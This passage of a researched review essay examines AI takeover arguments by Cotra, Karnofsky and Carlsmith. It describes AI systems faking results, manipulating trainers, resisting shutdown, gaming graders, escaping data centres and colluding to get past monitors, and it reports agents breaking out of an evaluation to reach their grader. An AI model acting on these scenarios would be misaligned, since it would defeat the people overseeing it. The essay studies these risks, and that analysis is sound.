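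Suppose Alex learns the second lesson, and that it earns 80 by continuing to please people and 100 from a successful takeover. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p* and a failed attempt earns *F*, trying is worthwhile when 100*p* + (1 − *p*)*F* is more than 80. A heavier penalty lowers *F*, so Alex needs a higher chance of success before trying is worthwhile.

| Reward for a failed attempt | Chance of success needed before trying | Share of attempts that fail at that point |
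|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 1 in 5 |
| −100 | 90% | 1 in 10 |
| −900 | 98% | 1 in 50 |

The heavier penalty delays the attempt, and people could use that time. It also makes them less likely to ever see another attempt fail.

Changing rewards after the fact adds to the problem. If Magma finds out in March that Alex cheated in January, it can replace January's high reward with a low one and train Alex on the corrected record. Cotra explained in the comments on her essay that each such correction favours a model that cares about the final record over one that cares about its first rating. Such a model usually behaves better, because it expects somebody to check its work later. But it would also accept bad ratings for a while if it expected to end up in charge of the records.

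People therefore get a second try after a failed takeover, but they may know less than they did on the first. Before the penalty, they could see that Alex was willing to seize control. Afterwards they see good behaviour, which they would see whether the penalty had removed that willingness or only taught Alex to wait. Cotra thinks optimists and pessimists could argue over the same test results for years. By the time the evidence is beyond dispute, a takeover attempt might be only months away.

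This argument relies heavily on assuming a naive safety effort. A company that had just stopped a coup could do more than penalize Alex. It could shut Alex down, although Cotra points out that a competitor might then deploy something similar. The *Appendices* also suggest studying a model's internal workings to find out what it is trying to do, and having different models monitor one another. Her argument is a good reason not to respond to a failed takeover with penalties alone, but it doesn't establish that people would learn nothing from one. Researchers would need experiments to find out how real models respond to training against deception.

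### Does the conclusion survive slower progress?

Cotra says the story has a sharper takeoff and a shorter time until transformative AI than her median view. She mainly expects AI to improve more slowly, different models to specialise in different work, and developers to keep training large models over many years, with no real line between deploying one model and training the next. She still thinks a more realistic story would lead to the same broad conclusion unless it changed one of her three assumptions.

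The argument about ratings still applies if progress is gradual. Evaluators make predictable mistakes that a model can learn to exploit, whether AI takes two years or twenty to become transformative. The argument about patience may even be stronger, because continuous deployment gives people more rounds in which to catch bad behaviour, penalise it, and train the next version on the result.

The contrast between laboratory and deployment applies less well to continuous deployment. Alex goes straight from a controlled environment into a world that it quickly makes unrecognisable, whereas each continuously deployed version meets conditions only slightly different from its predecessor's. If one version finds a new way to fake its results and somebody notices, developers can train the next version on that case before conditions have changed much.

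People can still lose control gradually, without anything like Alex's sudden release. Suppose they can check everything AI produces this year, but its output doubles every year while their capacity to check it grows by 20% a year. They could check 60% of it next year, 36% the year after, and less than 8% five years from now.

Gradual improvement doesn't guarantee that early attempts will be clumsy either. Like the AI in Yudkowsky's example of concealment, a model might behave well until it can deceive people competently. One commenter on the essay suggests that researchers would have a better chance of preventing this if they could detect when a model has thought of deceiving them and is refraining only because of the risk.

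Cotra names one possible exception to her claim. Slower progress might produce other models almost as capable as Alex, which people could use to supervise it, and these models might do the job better than humans would. She doubts that anyone could easily make this reliable, and she isn't sure how much time people would have to try. Using AI to make AI safe has since become every AI company's plan, according to *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan* (Wilbin, 2026), an interview for the podcast *80,000 Hours*. AI supervision would help most if the supervisors were honest, but developers may have trained them in the same way as Alex.

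Cotra's qualification about changing one of the three assumptions weakens the claim considerably. Slower progress gives companies time to replace a naive safety effort with a better one, and gives governments time to restrain a race. So her conditional conclusion mostly still holds, but its conditions are less likely to be met. Cotra isn't very hopeful about this. She expects that if enormously powerful AI is possible, somebody, perhaps an authoritarian government, will race to build it, and everyone else will feel pressure to keep up.

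### Might training make Alex honest after all?

Commenters on the forum versions of the essay raised several objections, and Cotra answered some at length. One commenter argued that many of the things evaluators want never conflict with reward. For example, lab training never rewards Alex for injuring people or taking power from its evaluators. Aims such as not harming people are also simple, and training rewards them consistently, so Alex should come to care about them a great deal early on. A takeover would then go against much of Alex's motivation.

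Cotra agreed that the laboratory does not directly reward anything like killing people, and that the first transformative systems will probably have messy motives. But she thinks that in almost every complicated task, a model could do slightly better by thinking about its reward and not being entirely frank, so the pressure in that direction is constant. The commenter found this "pretty convincing" but asked whether reward-seeking would replace Alex's other motives or exist alongside them.

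If reward-seeking only joins Alex's other motives, Alex might shade its reports to please its evaluators and still refuse to hurt anybody, like many human employees. The *Appendices* discuss a related hope, based on how children learn not to steal. Adults easily catch small children stealing, and most children grow up to avoid it even when they could get away with it. Cotra gives two reasons for doubting that Alex would develop in the same way. Early training might instil other habits that happened to earn reward, such as curiosity. Alex has also read many papers about reinforcement learning by the time the rewards begin, so it is less impressionable than a child.

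The second reason can also support the opposite conclusion. Alex has read about many honest people too, and training might strengthen that kind of character before Alex starts looking for ways round its evaluators. Cotra calls it brittle to bet that training will favour niceness when another strategy consistently gets more reward. That seems a fair warning to developers, but it leaves the probability very uncertain.

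She also describes evidence that would change her mind. For example, researchers would show that a model can recognise red, reward it for approaching red objects, and correctly predict that it will approach purple ones instead. Many such predictions would make her more willing to believe that researchers can tell when training will fail to find the highest-scoring strategy. In 2022 she didn't expect experiments on existing models to settle much, and compared them to experiments aliens might run on mice to find out whether humans will conquer the aliens. The comparison has become weaker since then. OpenAI's o3, for example, has reasoned explicitly and at length about whether it is in an alignment test.

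### Models may not care about reward

Another objection is that reinforcement learning doesn't produce models that want reward. In the best-known version, a researcher who writes as TurnTrout argues that such models won't come to value their reward signal for its own sake, because reward works more like a chisel that shapes how a model thinks. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* quotes this argument and accepts it, but prefers a narrower wording.

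A commenter on Cotra's essay added that reward would be hard for a model to learn to care about, because the model sees text and images while it works but doesn't see the reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but they mostly care about their children.

Someone else replied that the argument doesn't require Alex to think about reward. Magma has selected a model that finds creative ways to get high reward across a huge range of tasks, so the best guess is that it will also do so in new situations, whatever is going on inside it. The first commenter then suggested cases where this wouldn't lead to a lasting takeover, such as a model that rewrites its training program, gives itself one perfect score and stops. The reply was that Magma would keep training that behaviour away until it had a model that seized power and kept it.

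Cotra also replies in the essay itself to critics who doubt that Alex would seek reward. If Alex cares about something else, she writes, Magma is effectively trying to control an advanced alien species. Whatever the aliens want, they can probably get more of it if humans don't decide which of them continue to exist. Alex might want to help humanity, but Cotra sees no reason to expect this by default, because a model with almost any long-term goal would have behaved the same way in the lab.

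This assumes that Alex has long-term goals. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that one can describe almost any behaviour as pursuing some goal, but usually a very odd one, such as taking exactly this action in exactly these circumstances. A goal like that gives a model no reason to seize power. Cotra's partial answer is that Magma deliberately trains Alex to make long-range plans so that it can make discoveries. But Alex could plan years ahead for someone else without having long-term goals of its own.

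The defender of Cotra's argument also conceded that a mixture of simple habits might score almost as well in training as deliberate reward-seeking. If so, theory alone can't predict which one training will produce. The defender conceded, too, that AI systems might plausibly seize power in non-catastrophic ways first, which could give people a chance to change course. People would then get some retries, but what they learned would depend on whether they responded with more than penalties.

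*Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* objects more broadly that there is no good evidence that future language models will threaten humanity without anyone prompting them towards a large-scale task. This doesn't affect Cotra's story much, since Magma gives its copies about as large a task as one could imagine. The essay presents competitive pressure to automate economic decisions as a greater worry, which is closer to Christiano's concern.

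### Research agents in 2026

So far, events have followed Cotra's main expectation more closely than the Magma story. Companies have released one model after another and used each to help develop the next. In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) writes that AI has become good enough to automate a major component of AI research and development, the writing of code, and that developers increasingly use AI to write the tests and check the code too. When AI both writes and checks the code, people have to judge more of the work by whether it passes the AI's checks, which is a small step towards the position of Magma's researchers.

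Clark also cites estimates from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR defines a model's *time horizon* as the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes at a given success rate, here 50%.

| Year | Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | about 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | about 6 hours |
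| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |

From 2022 to 2025, each year's figure was eight to ten times the one before. That growth is extremely fast, but it shows no obvious jump like the one between Alex and earlier models. The figures also don't measure how much of the research AI could do alone. Cotra's test for full automation is whether the leading company could fire all its technical staff and slow down by less than 25%. In May 2026, Clark still described AI as speeding up the people who do the work.

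*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes a fairly general tendency in these models to seek *apparent* success, meaning that they try to look as if they have done a task well, possibly at the expense of other aims. Cotra predicted something close to this for the laboratory. But Redwood Research attributes much of the behaviour to a jumble of motives that did well in training. It doesn't think the models have coherent misaligned goals or are sabotaging anything on purpose. The evidence is therefore much stronger for Cotra's account of what ratings reward than for her prediction that a model will eventually plan a takeover.

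An incident in July 2026 came closer to the second half of her story. AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research investigated, and METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored. They had left their test environment in pursuit of their grader, which is roughly what Cotra expects Alex to do. But the break-in was far from a takeover, and people were able to investigate it.

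OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of such incidents. This is evidence against Cotra's first assumption, that companies will race forward, but it is modest because slowing one kind of training is much easier than stopping short of a model that could defeat humanity.

In her interview with Wiblin, Cotra says there is a pretty good chance that the world of 2050 will differ from today's as much as today's differs from that of hunter-gatherers. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) proposes watching for a population of AI systems that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans, which she thinks could plausibly exist within five to ten years. Until then, copies of a model like Alex would have a practical reason not to eliminate people, because the copies would need people to run the power stations and chip factories.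 They could still take control of their own rewards and leave people to do that work.

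## Karnofsky: AI systems that outnumber the people overseeing them

In Cotra's story, the copies of Alex become far better at science than the people who trained them. Holden Karnofsky argues in "AI could defeat all of us combined" (2022) that even AI systems no more capable than people could win a conflict with humanity, because there could be so many of these systems and they could control so many resources.

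Karnofsky sets aside why AI would turn on people and asks readers to suppose that, "for some weird reason", people keep building AI systems that work together to overthrow humanity. By defeat he means that the AI kills, enslaves or forcibly contains everyone, so humanity would get no second attempt. He compares this to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

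### How many copies?

Karnofsky assumes that around 2036 somebody trains an AI that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so the computing power used for training would be enough to run a great many copies. He measures it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and uses two figures:

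- **Training:** 10³⁰ FLOP in total.
- **Running one copy at human speed:** 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.

Dividing the first by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds of work. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so that is roughly 300 million years of work, or 300 million copies working for a year. According to Karnofsky, that is over 1,000 times the staff of Google or Intel. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more cheaply, which could soon bring their number into the billions.

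He based both figures on *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a report about how much computing power transformative AI will need. The training figure is about ten times the report's central estimate of the computing power that will be available in 2036. Karnofsky describes his figure for running a model as a tenth of the report's central estimate, but it is a tenth only of the estimate for the human brain. Cotra expects a transformative model to need about ten times as much computing power as a brain. The table keeps Karnofsky's training figure and changes the figure for running a model.

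| FLOP per second for one copy | Where the figure comes from | Copies working for a year | Share of the world's working-age population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | Karnofsky | 300 million | 6% |
| 10¹⁵ | Cotra's central estimate for the brain | 30 million | 0.6% |
| 10¹⁶ | Cotra's central estimate for a transformative model | 3 million | 0.06% |

So if running each copy takes ten times as much compute, a tenth as many copies can run. Karnofsky says that using the report's central estimates throughout would strengthen his point, and he is mostly right. Cotra's median estimates for training run from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP, depending on how long a model must work before it gets useful feedback. With her estimate of 10¹⁶ for running a model, the lowest training estimate gives only 30 million copies, but any training estimate above 10³² gives more than Karnofsky's 300 million.

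A system that is harder to train produces a larger population because Cotra estimates the computing power used in training by multiplying what the model needs to run by the amount of experience it needs to learn. Karnofsky divides by what the model needs to run, so his 300 million years is the amount of experience the model had in training. The population is enormous because these models learn so slowly. If a new method let AI learn a job from 30 years of experience, as people do, the computing power used in training would run only 30 copies for a year. The company would presumably own much more hardware than that, but you could no longer use the calculation to estimate the number of copies. Similarly, *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI labour would be small compared with human labour if really good software arrived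 within about four years.

A reader asked Karnofsky what happens if the developer spends its whole budget on training. He replied that a company able to raise the money for a speculative project could probably raise the same amount again once the project had worked. He also isn't committed to the exact inputs, and in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepts most of the criticisms he has heard of Cotra's report.

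Underestimating the running cost might also matter only briefly. *Economic impact of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. At that rate, a tenfold higher running cost would delay reaching the same AI population by about eleven months. However, the measurements cover maths, science and games of skill, and prices may fall more slowly for other work.

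### What the hardware could already run

Denain, Ho and Sevilla made the nearest modern counterpart to this calculation in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Epoch AI, October 2025). They estimate that OpenAI had enough computing power to run tens of millions of "digital workers", but only on the narrow set of tasks AI could do at the time. They call the estimate speculative. It is about the same as the figure in the middle row of the table, but for a date a decade earlier than Karnofsky's. It measures how many digital workers the hardware could support, not how many were actually at work.

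Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a possible future in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or 100,000, so each person is responsible for what 100 to 1,000 people do now. If Google's entire staff supervised Karnofsky's 300 million copies full-time, each employee would have over 1,000 of them. Anthropic hasn't reached these ratios, but The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at the company.

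### Why numbers make correction harder

Suppose a company runs 300 million copies of an AI system and employs 100,000 reviewers, each of whom can check the day's work of eight copies. Together they check 800,000 copies a day, so each copy gets checked about once a year. With 30 million copies, each would get checked about every five weeks.

That is enough to find ordinary faults. If 1% of the copies were falsifying results in a recognisable way, reviewers would find about 8,000 cases on the first day. Copies of one model tend to share its faults, so a few cases might show what was wrong with all of them. But if the work were difficult, such as designing a new chip, a reviewer might need five days to understand what one copy did in a day. The reviewers would then get through 20,000 copies a day, and a copy would wait an average of about 40 years for its next check. A shortage of reviewers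 therefore does the most damage when misbehaviour is rare or hard to recognise.

Copies may also be able to keep a shared plan secret more easily than people. A fraud involving thousands of employees will probably fail because somebody reports it. Copies of the same model had the same training, so if one is willing to take part, most of the others may be too. Karnofsky doesn't think communication would be much of an obstacle, since the copies could open email accounts and write to each other.

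Shutting down one system doesn't help much if millions of others have the same problem, and people may not know where all of them are. Karnofsky imagines AI systems setting up a "headquarters" on servers rented by human allies they have paid, deceived or blackmailed. Or the systems might stay on their company's servers and fake the records so that they appear to be hard at work for the company.

A hidden site might not have to be very large. Using Karnofsky's figure for the compute each copy needs, a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second could run ten copies, so 10,000 such chips could run 100,000. Using Cotra's figure, they could run only 1,000, which would still be a sizeable research organisation but much less of a match for an army.

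Karnofsky says that keeping the number of AI systems low wouldn't remove the danger. He cites the researcher Carl Shulman, who describes a world full of unused computing power as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single escaped system could make a few copies of itself, earn money, rent more servers and multiply. To outsiders, this might look like a few people running a trading firm.

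### Stumbling into catastrophe

The 2022 essay says little about how people would let this happen. Karnofsky describes the scenario he treats as the default in a 2023 story, *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, which assumes that people do little to prepare for misaligned AI.

The story begins a few years before transformative AI, with systems that answer customers' questions. Some give false information about products or explain how to do dangerous things. Companies train them not to, and the problems become much rarer. Some people conclude that the market ensures safety, since nobody can sell a product that keeps misbehaving.

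A few years later, companies are giving AI open-ended jobs, such as designing a car that outsells the current ones. Systems that are supposed to improve algorithms sometimes fake the data, and systems told to make money break into bank accounts. Others manipulate the people training them into giving them better ratings or refusing to shut them down. The companies penalise the behaviour, as Magma did, and incidents become rarer again, though the systems may only be learning not to get caught.

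Two employees then argue about whether to build a model ten times larger. One has a chart showing that incidents have fallen sharply as models have become more powerful, and projects that a large enough model would cause none. The other replies that the chart would look the same if the models were getting more patient and better at hiding things. Researchers spent a week studying an AI that had stolen money and still couldn't explain why. The worried employee asks for a pause, then regulation, then tighter security, and finally just a bigger safety budget, and is told each time that competitors would get ahead.

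Versions of this argument take place in many companies while AI systems take over corporate finances, help to draft laws and manage fleets of drones. Other AI systems build and train many of these systems. The warnings become more serious. One AI robs a bank after the AI systems guarding it switch off its security. A party devoted to AI rights takes over a small country, and many people suspect that AI has bribed or manipulated its members. Tools for reading a model's internal workings often suggest that it aims to gain as much power as it can without people noticing, but experts disagree about whether to trust the readings.

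At this point in Karnofsky's story, many people want to stop AI development, but he writes that "it's just too late". People get many chances to retry, but the problem grows faster than they can correct it. By the time anyone has worked out what caused an incident, developers have greatly improved the AI responsible, and AI has more influence over the economy. For example, suppose an investigation takes six months and the number of AI copies doubles every three. If 10 million copies are running when the investigation starts, 40 million will be running when it ends, and many of them will be copies of a newer model that nobody has investigated.

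A reader objected that people would notice most of these failures, since robbery victims, for example, call the police. The reader added that a developer could keep automatic records and have a person approve each plan before the AI carries it out. Karnofsky replied that these precautions might help but would be slower and more complicated. He expects companies to skip them once AI seems to do better with less interference. The reader also doubted that AI would accidentally learn to plot a takeover, which requires much more foresight than writing faulty code. Karnofsky thinks such foresight will become more likely as people give AI more ambitious tasks.

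People in Karnofsky's story notice quite a lot, including the thefts, but they mostly respond badly. The outcome therefore depends heavily on his assumption that companies will reject every call for caution because of competition. A rule that applied to all the companies would remove the worried employee's main difficulty if it came early enough.

### Turning off the power

The copies run on machines that people own, using electricity that people generate. Karnofsky agrees that this dependence would make it harder for AI systems to act against people, but he doesn't find it very comforting. He thinks AI systems could obtain servers that are safe from shutdown, and enough military equipment or human allies that governments would hesitate to attack them, as governments hesitate to attack many small countries today.

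His own calculation gives some reason for more optimism. The first 300 million copies would run on hardware that one company controls, perhaps in a few data centres, where they would be easiest to switch off. They would be much harder to remove once they had spread through the economy. People may therefore have some time to stop them by turning off the power, if they discover the problem and are willing to lose the copies' work.

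The copies' dependence on human workers gives people less control later on. Power companies sell electricity without asking customers how they will use it, and their engineers might keep working for an AI that paid or threatened them. Cotra's test of whether AI could survive without people is therefore a better guide to when it could kill them and still survive than to when it could take control.

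### Would the copies act together?

Several companies and governments will probably have powerful AI, and their systems might keep one another in check. Karnofsky argues that this won't help if the AI systems have different goals from humans and are willing to cooperate against people. In that case, the important comparison is between the total number and resources of AI systems and those of people.

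One reader argued that even a small difference in goals might set two powerful AI systems against each other, and that fierce competition between them could give people time to react. Karnofsky said it was unclear whether such systems would cooperate, but he thinks there is at least a reasonably high chance that systems built by very similar methods would share many goals, or would find it easier to cooperate with one another than with humans.

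This seems more plausible for copies of one model than for systems from rival developers. But even copies of the same model might disagree if their goals depend on their own situations. For example, a copy whose goal is high ratings for its own work gains nothing from a takeover that rewards only the other copies.

Karnofsky expects some warning signs of a takeover, but not enough to stop it reliably. He points out that in civil wars and revolutions, people can start fighting suddenly once they think they can win together. The same reader observed that humans could also unite quickly, since nearly everyone would lose from a takeover, though humanity has not always dealt well with global problems.

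### Using AI to check AI

A company with too few human reviewers could use some of its AI systems to check the rest. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Karnofsky suggests rewarding certain systems only for finding misleading answers or security flaws, including ones that other systems would rather hide. Several of these auditors could compete to find flaws the others had missed, so none could count on keeping a flaw secret. If the auditors are honest, large numbers become an advantage, because the company can produce millions of reviewers as easily as millions of workers.

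The auditors might instead cooperate with the systems they audit. Karnofsky suggests making this harder by using models that differ from one another, including some with limited abilities. A powerful system would then have to deceive several kinds of AI as well as the humans.

People may also struggle to judge what the auditors tell them. Karnofsky imagines an eight-year-old who has asked one adult to find out whether another is lying. The two adults argue, and the child has to decide which to believe. He doesn't know whether the child could work it out, and thinks it would depend on the details.

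He has little sympathy for anyone who puts the chance of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. In *Success without dignity*, he argues that people have a nontrivial chance of avoiding a takeover even if the field working to prevent it hardly grows.

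## Carlsmith: four ways AI systems could be able to take over

Karnofsky's argument is about AI systems that work together, though he is unsure whether they would. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, Carlsmith examines the no-retries premise for cases where they don't or can't work together, and asks whether a critical try has to occur at all. His answer depends on how many AI systems it would take to overpower humanity and whether they would need to coordinate.

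### A final failure may be very unlikely

In a sense, any action that relies on an assumption is a critical try if disaster would follow from the assumption being false, as with the sip of water that might be poisoned. Carlsmith also imagines a small, novel experiment near a supervolcano. If the experiment set off an eruption that killed everyone, nobody could learn from the mistake and try again. But the scientists would have little reason to worry if existing evidence suggested that such an eruption was extremely unlikely.

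All existential risks are final by definition, so you can't use finality to decide which of them deserve attention. The word "first" doesn't help much either. If you never want to get an upset stomach from bottled water, every bottle has to be safe, not just the first. The no-retries premise is alarming only if failure is also reasonably likely, which Carlsmith thinks might well be true of misaligned AI.

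People also sometimes get something complicated right the first time, as with the moon landing. Carlsmith writes that they generally do this by working in lower-stakes settings that resemble the real one closely enough to make them confident. He thinks a core part of the worry about critical tries is that nobody can prepare in this way for advanced AI. But even if the no-retries premise is true and a takeover would be final, researchers might still learn enough beforehand from experiments, or from catching AI systems in failed attempts.

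### One system or several

Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage. The single-moment version involves only the first.

| Kind of advantage | When it exists | What disaster also requires | How far people could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI system could take over without help from other AI systems | That system tries | Plausible, if the rest of the world stays strong enough relative to each system |
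| Coordination | A set of AI systems could take over together and is able to coordinate | They all choose to, and do coordinate | Harder, but people could rely less on AI to restrain AI, or prevent the systems from coordinating |
| Short-term correlation | People would lose control if a set of AI systems all sought power within a fairly short time, even without coordinating | They all do so within that time | Harder still, because preventing coordination isn't enough |
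| Long-term correlation | The same, but over a fairly long time | They all do so over the longer time | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have time to correct each case |

Carlsmith admits that the two correlation advantages stretch the meaning of "strategic", since the systems have no common strategy. The systems might even be fighting one another while people lose control to all of them.

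When a takeover needs several systems, all of them have to be willing to seize power. Suppose it needs three, and each has a 10% chance of being willing. If those chances are independent, the chance that all three are willing is one in a thousand. If the three are copies of one model, it might be close to one in ten. In his 2025 essay *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, Carlsmith says the correlation between the systems' misalignment matters a lot. For example, a takeover that needs help from a second company's AI is less likely if that company uses notably different training methods.

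This requires a way to count AI systems. In 2024, Carlsmith treated copies of a model as one agent if they had a common origin and were working towards the same outcome. In his analogy, clones of an altruist would count as one agent because they all want the same things to happen, but clones of an egoist wouldn't. By this rule, Karnofsky's 300 million copies could be a single agent with a unilateral advantage or 300 million agents that would have to coordinate.

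In 2025, Carlsmith replaced this with a simpler rule, under which each copy of a model is a separate AI. He would still call it a unilateral takeover if one copy escaped, multiplied and took control. The new rule moves many cases from the first row of the table to the second. The danger is the same, but it is more obvious that monitoring the messages between copies might help.

### Guarding AI with AI

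A unilateral advantage looks like the easiest kind to prevent, but preventing it may depend heavily on other AIs. Carlsmith suggests that defending a network against a superintelligent hacker might take a superintelligent defender. Supervising an assistant whose behaviour no human understands might take another AI that does, and a country facing an AI-run army might need an AI-run army of its own.

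This suggests an argument that avoiding one kind of advantage creates another:

1. At some point, people will build an AI system, Agent A, that would have a unilateral advantage unless other powerful AI agents held it back.
2. People will therefore rely on Agents B, C and D to do so.
3. If B, C and D joined A instead, nobody else could stop them.
4. So the four agents together have a coordination advantage.

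Carlsmith thinks the first step is likely to come true if AI development continues unabated, though he gives several reasons why it might not. AI that isn't an agent, or technology whose workings people can verify, could do some of the guarding. Humans can do some of it too, and defence might be much easier than attack in some areas.

Carlsmith finds a gap between the last two steps. Agents that are strong enough to take over together may still have no way of acting together. For example, a company might use agent A to design drugs, B to read A's network traffic, and C to check A's orders for chemicals. B and C can send only "approve" or "stop" to a human supervisor, and they can't exchange messages with A or each other. The three could defeat the company if they joined forces, but they have no obvious way to arrange it. Carlsmith thinks that preventing coordination could be an important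 defence against AI that is only somewhat superhuman, and that too few people study it. He expects coordination to be difficult to prevent among highly superintelligent agents, especially if they interact in ways that people can't understand.

Carlsmith's 2025 essay makes the gap look narrower. He points out that AI systems can coordinate without communicating, by anticipating one another's behaviour. B might approve suspicious traffic because it expects C to approve the matching order. B and C might also stop doing their jobs for separate reasons, which would free A without any coordination. So even if the company closed every communication channel between the systems, it could still face a short-term correlation advantage.

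Carlsmith summarises his essay *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (September 2025) in an introduction to his series on solving the alignment problem. He writes that the main obstacle to restricting a superintelligence is that it may have ways to go rogue that humans could neither think of nor detect. People might overcome this with help from other AI, starting with weaker systems that they have more reason to trust and building up from there. If they have to use AI they don't trust, he considers attempts to restrict a full superintelligence "extremely dicey".

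### Escapes days apart and months apart

To illustrate a takeover without coordination, Carlsmith imagines that Agent A escapes from an AI company, copies itself, and starts seeking power on server farms in one country. Agent B later does something similar in another country, perhaps without knowing that A has escaped. People have a much better chance of staying in control if the second escape comes six months after the first rather than a few days after.

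Some made-up numbers show why. Suppose each agent starts with 1,000 computers and doubles that number every week until a response team starts work on it. There is only one team, which needs eight weeks to deal with an agent and will fail if the agent already controls more than 100,000 computers when the team starts. The team begins work on A immediately.

| Time between escapes | How long B spreads before the team is free | Computers B controls by then | Result |
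|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 52 days | about 172,000 | The team can't contain B |
| 10 days | 46 days | about 95,000 | The team can just contain B |
| 6 months | No time | 1,000 | The team contains B easily |

The agents are equally capable in all three cases. With six months between escapes, the team also has about four months to work out how A got away, and might close that route before B can use it. If the team could deal with an agent in three days, even the four-day gap would be long enough. Whether a gap is short therefore depends on how quickly people can notice and correct a failure.

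Spacing the escapes out doesn't help if people can't keep up with them. Suppose a new agent escapes every six weeks and each takes eight weeks to deal with. The team falls two weeks further behind with each escape. It reaches the fifth agent eight weeks after its escape, when that agent controls 256,000 computers. This is a long-term correlation advantage. The five escapes happen over nearly six months, and the team could have handled any one of them if it had been the only one.

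Carlsmith thinks it highly unlikely that many agents would seek power at exactly the same moment without coordinating, but he gives several reasons their attempts might come close together. A war or a natural disaster could give many systems a better chance of success at once, as in Christiano's correlated automation failure. One agent's escape could also encourage others, either because it causes enough disruption to help them or because they want a share of what it wins.

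Correcting the first failure might even make the second happen sooner. If people catch A and start inspecting every similar system, B has less to gain by waiting. You then couldn't treat the time between escapes as a matter of luck, because six months might shrink to a few days as soon as the response to A became public.

A commenter on *On first critical tries in AI alignment* doubted that simultaneous attempts were so unlikely, since many agents could treat almost any outside event as a signal to start seeking power. This seems right for copies of one model, which would probably react to the same news in similar ways. It is less clear why systems from different companies would all choose the same event.

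### From an advantage to a vulnerability

*When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* places the four kinds of advantage in a broader category, which Carlsmith calls a *global vulnerability condition*. In this condition, people stay in control only because AI systems don't choose to seek power, because people's active efforts to restrict them succeed, or because of some combination of the two. Carlsmith now interprets talk of a "first critical try" to mean that humanity will at some point enter such a condition.

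The new category includes some situations that the old ones left out, such as one where an AI could probably take over if it escaped from its data centre, but good security keeps it inside. The AI doesn't have a decisive strategic advantage because it can't get out, but people are still vulnerable because they might get no chance to correct a mistake about the security. In 2024, Carlsmith mentioned only briefly that relying on a claim about what an AI *can't* do is also a kind of critical try.

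A global vulnerability condition requires only a non-trivial chance that AI would succeed, which leaves some room for retries. If a group of AI systems attempted a takeover with a 5% chance of success, people would probably defeat them and could learn from it. But ten independent attempts at those odds would give AI about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. The no-retries premise then becomes a matter of degree, because each attempt could end people's chances to retry but probably wouldn't.

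Poor odds also give AI less reason to try. Carlsmith's example is an employee who could steal about $10 million by hacking her company's payment system, but would then have to go on the run. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with it. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money, how she feels about lying and stealing, how bad it would be to get caught, and how happy she is with her current life. If the theft were nearly certain to work and she could do it in a hundred ways, she could ignore the risk of failure and probably find a method that didn't bother her conscience. She would then only have to want the money more than her current life.

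This affects the second step of the single-moment version, which assumes that a misaligned AI with a decisive strategic advantage will use it. Carlsmith thinks the classic argument for that assumption works best when an AI can take over extremely easily and in many ways. In other cases, he thinks people need to look closely at the AI's options and motives, which his own 2021 report somewhat neglected. Thorstad challenges the mathematical support for a related claim, that agents with a wide variety of goals will seek power. He argues that theorems by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares and by Alexander Turner and colleagues don't establish what the argument needs.

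Carlsmith still finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligence would have a decisive strategic advantage if progress were extremely fast. But by the time it arrived, somewhat weaker AI would already have spent time improving cybersecurity and looking for holes in the monitoring, and other companies' systems would be improving quickly too. He thinks people may well be able to avoid a unilateral advantage for this reason. However, their defences would depend on powerful AI that might also go rogue, so he thinks they are on track to enter some kind of global vulnerability condition.

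One reader of Carlsmith's essay replied that the first such systems won't have to go rogue, because companies and armies will build them to fight their rivals. The reader expected people to hand over control gradually, since anyone who holds back will lose. The reader also expected these companies and armies to watch for any other AI trying to seize power, which would make a sudden takeover by a single system less likely. That last point supports Carlsmith's view that a unilateral advantage is the easier kind to avoid, but it doesn't make the future look much safer.

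A commenter on *On first critical tries in AI alignment* suggested that people could lose meaningful control before any AI system, or group of systems, gained a decisive strategic advantage. As AI improves, arrangements that keep humans in control may lose out to ones that don't, and any decisive advantage would come later, as a result. This is close to gradual disempowerment, and it is a real omission from the four kinds, which describe when AI could take control from people who want to keep it. People might stop exercising control well before then.

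One reader of Carlsmith's introduction to the series raised another worry about worlds with many AI systems, arguing that those that copy themselves and expand will eventually outnumber those that hold back for the sake of people. Another replied that a system with a large enough decisive strategic advantage could check its successors and keep its values stable, but that competing systems might not manage this. If so, preventing a unilateral advantage has a drawback. Others were less worried, arguing that AI that cares about people could expand too, and that other systems would have a reason to cooperate against one that aimed only at growth.

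### Does anyone have to take the risk?

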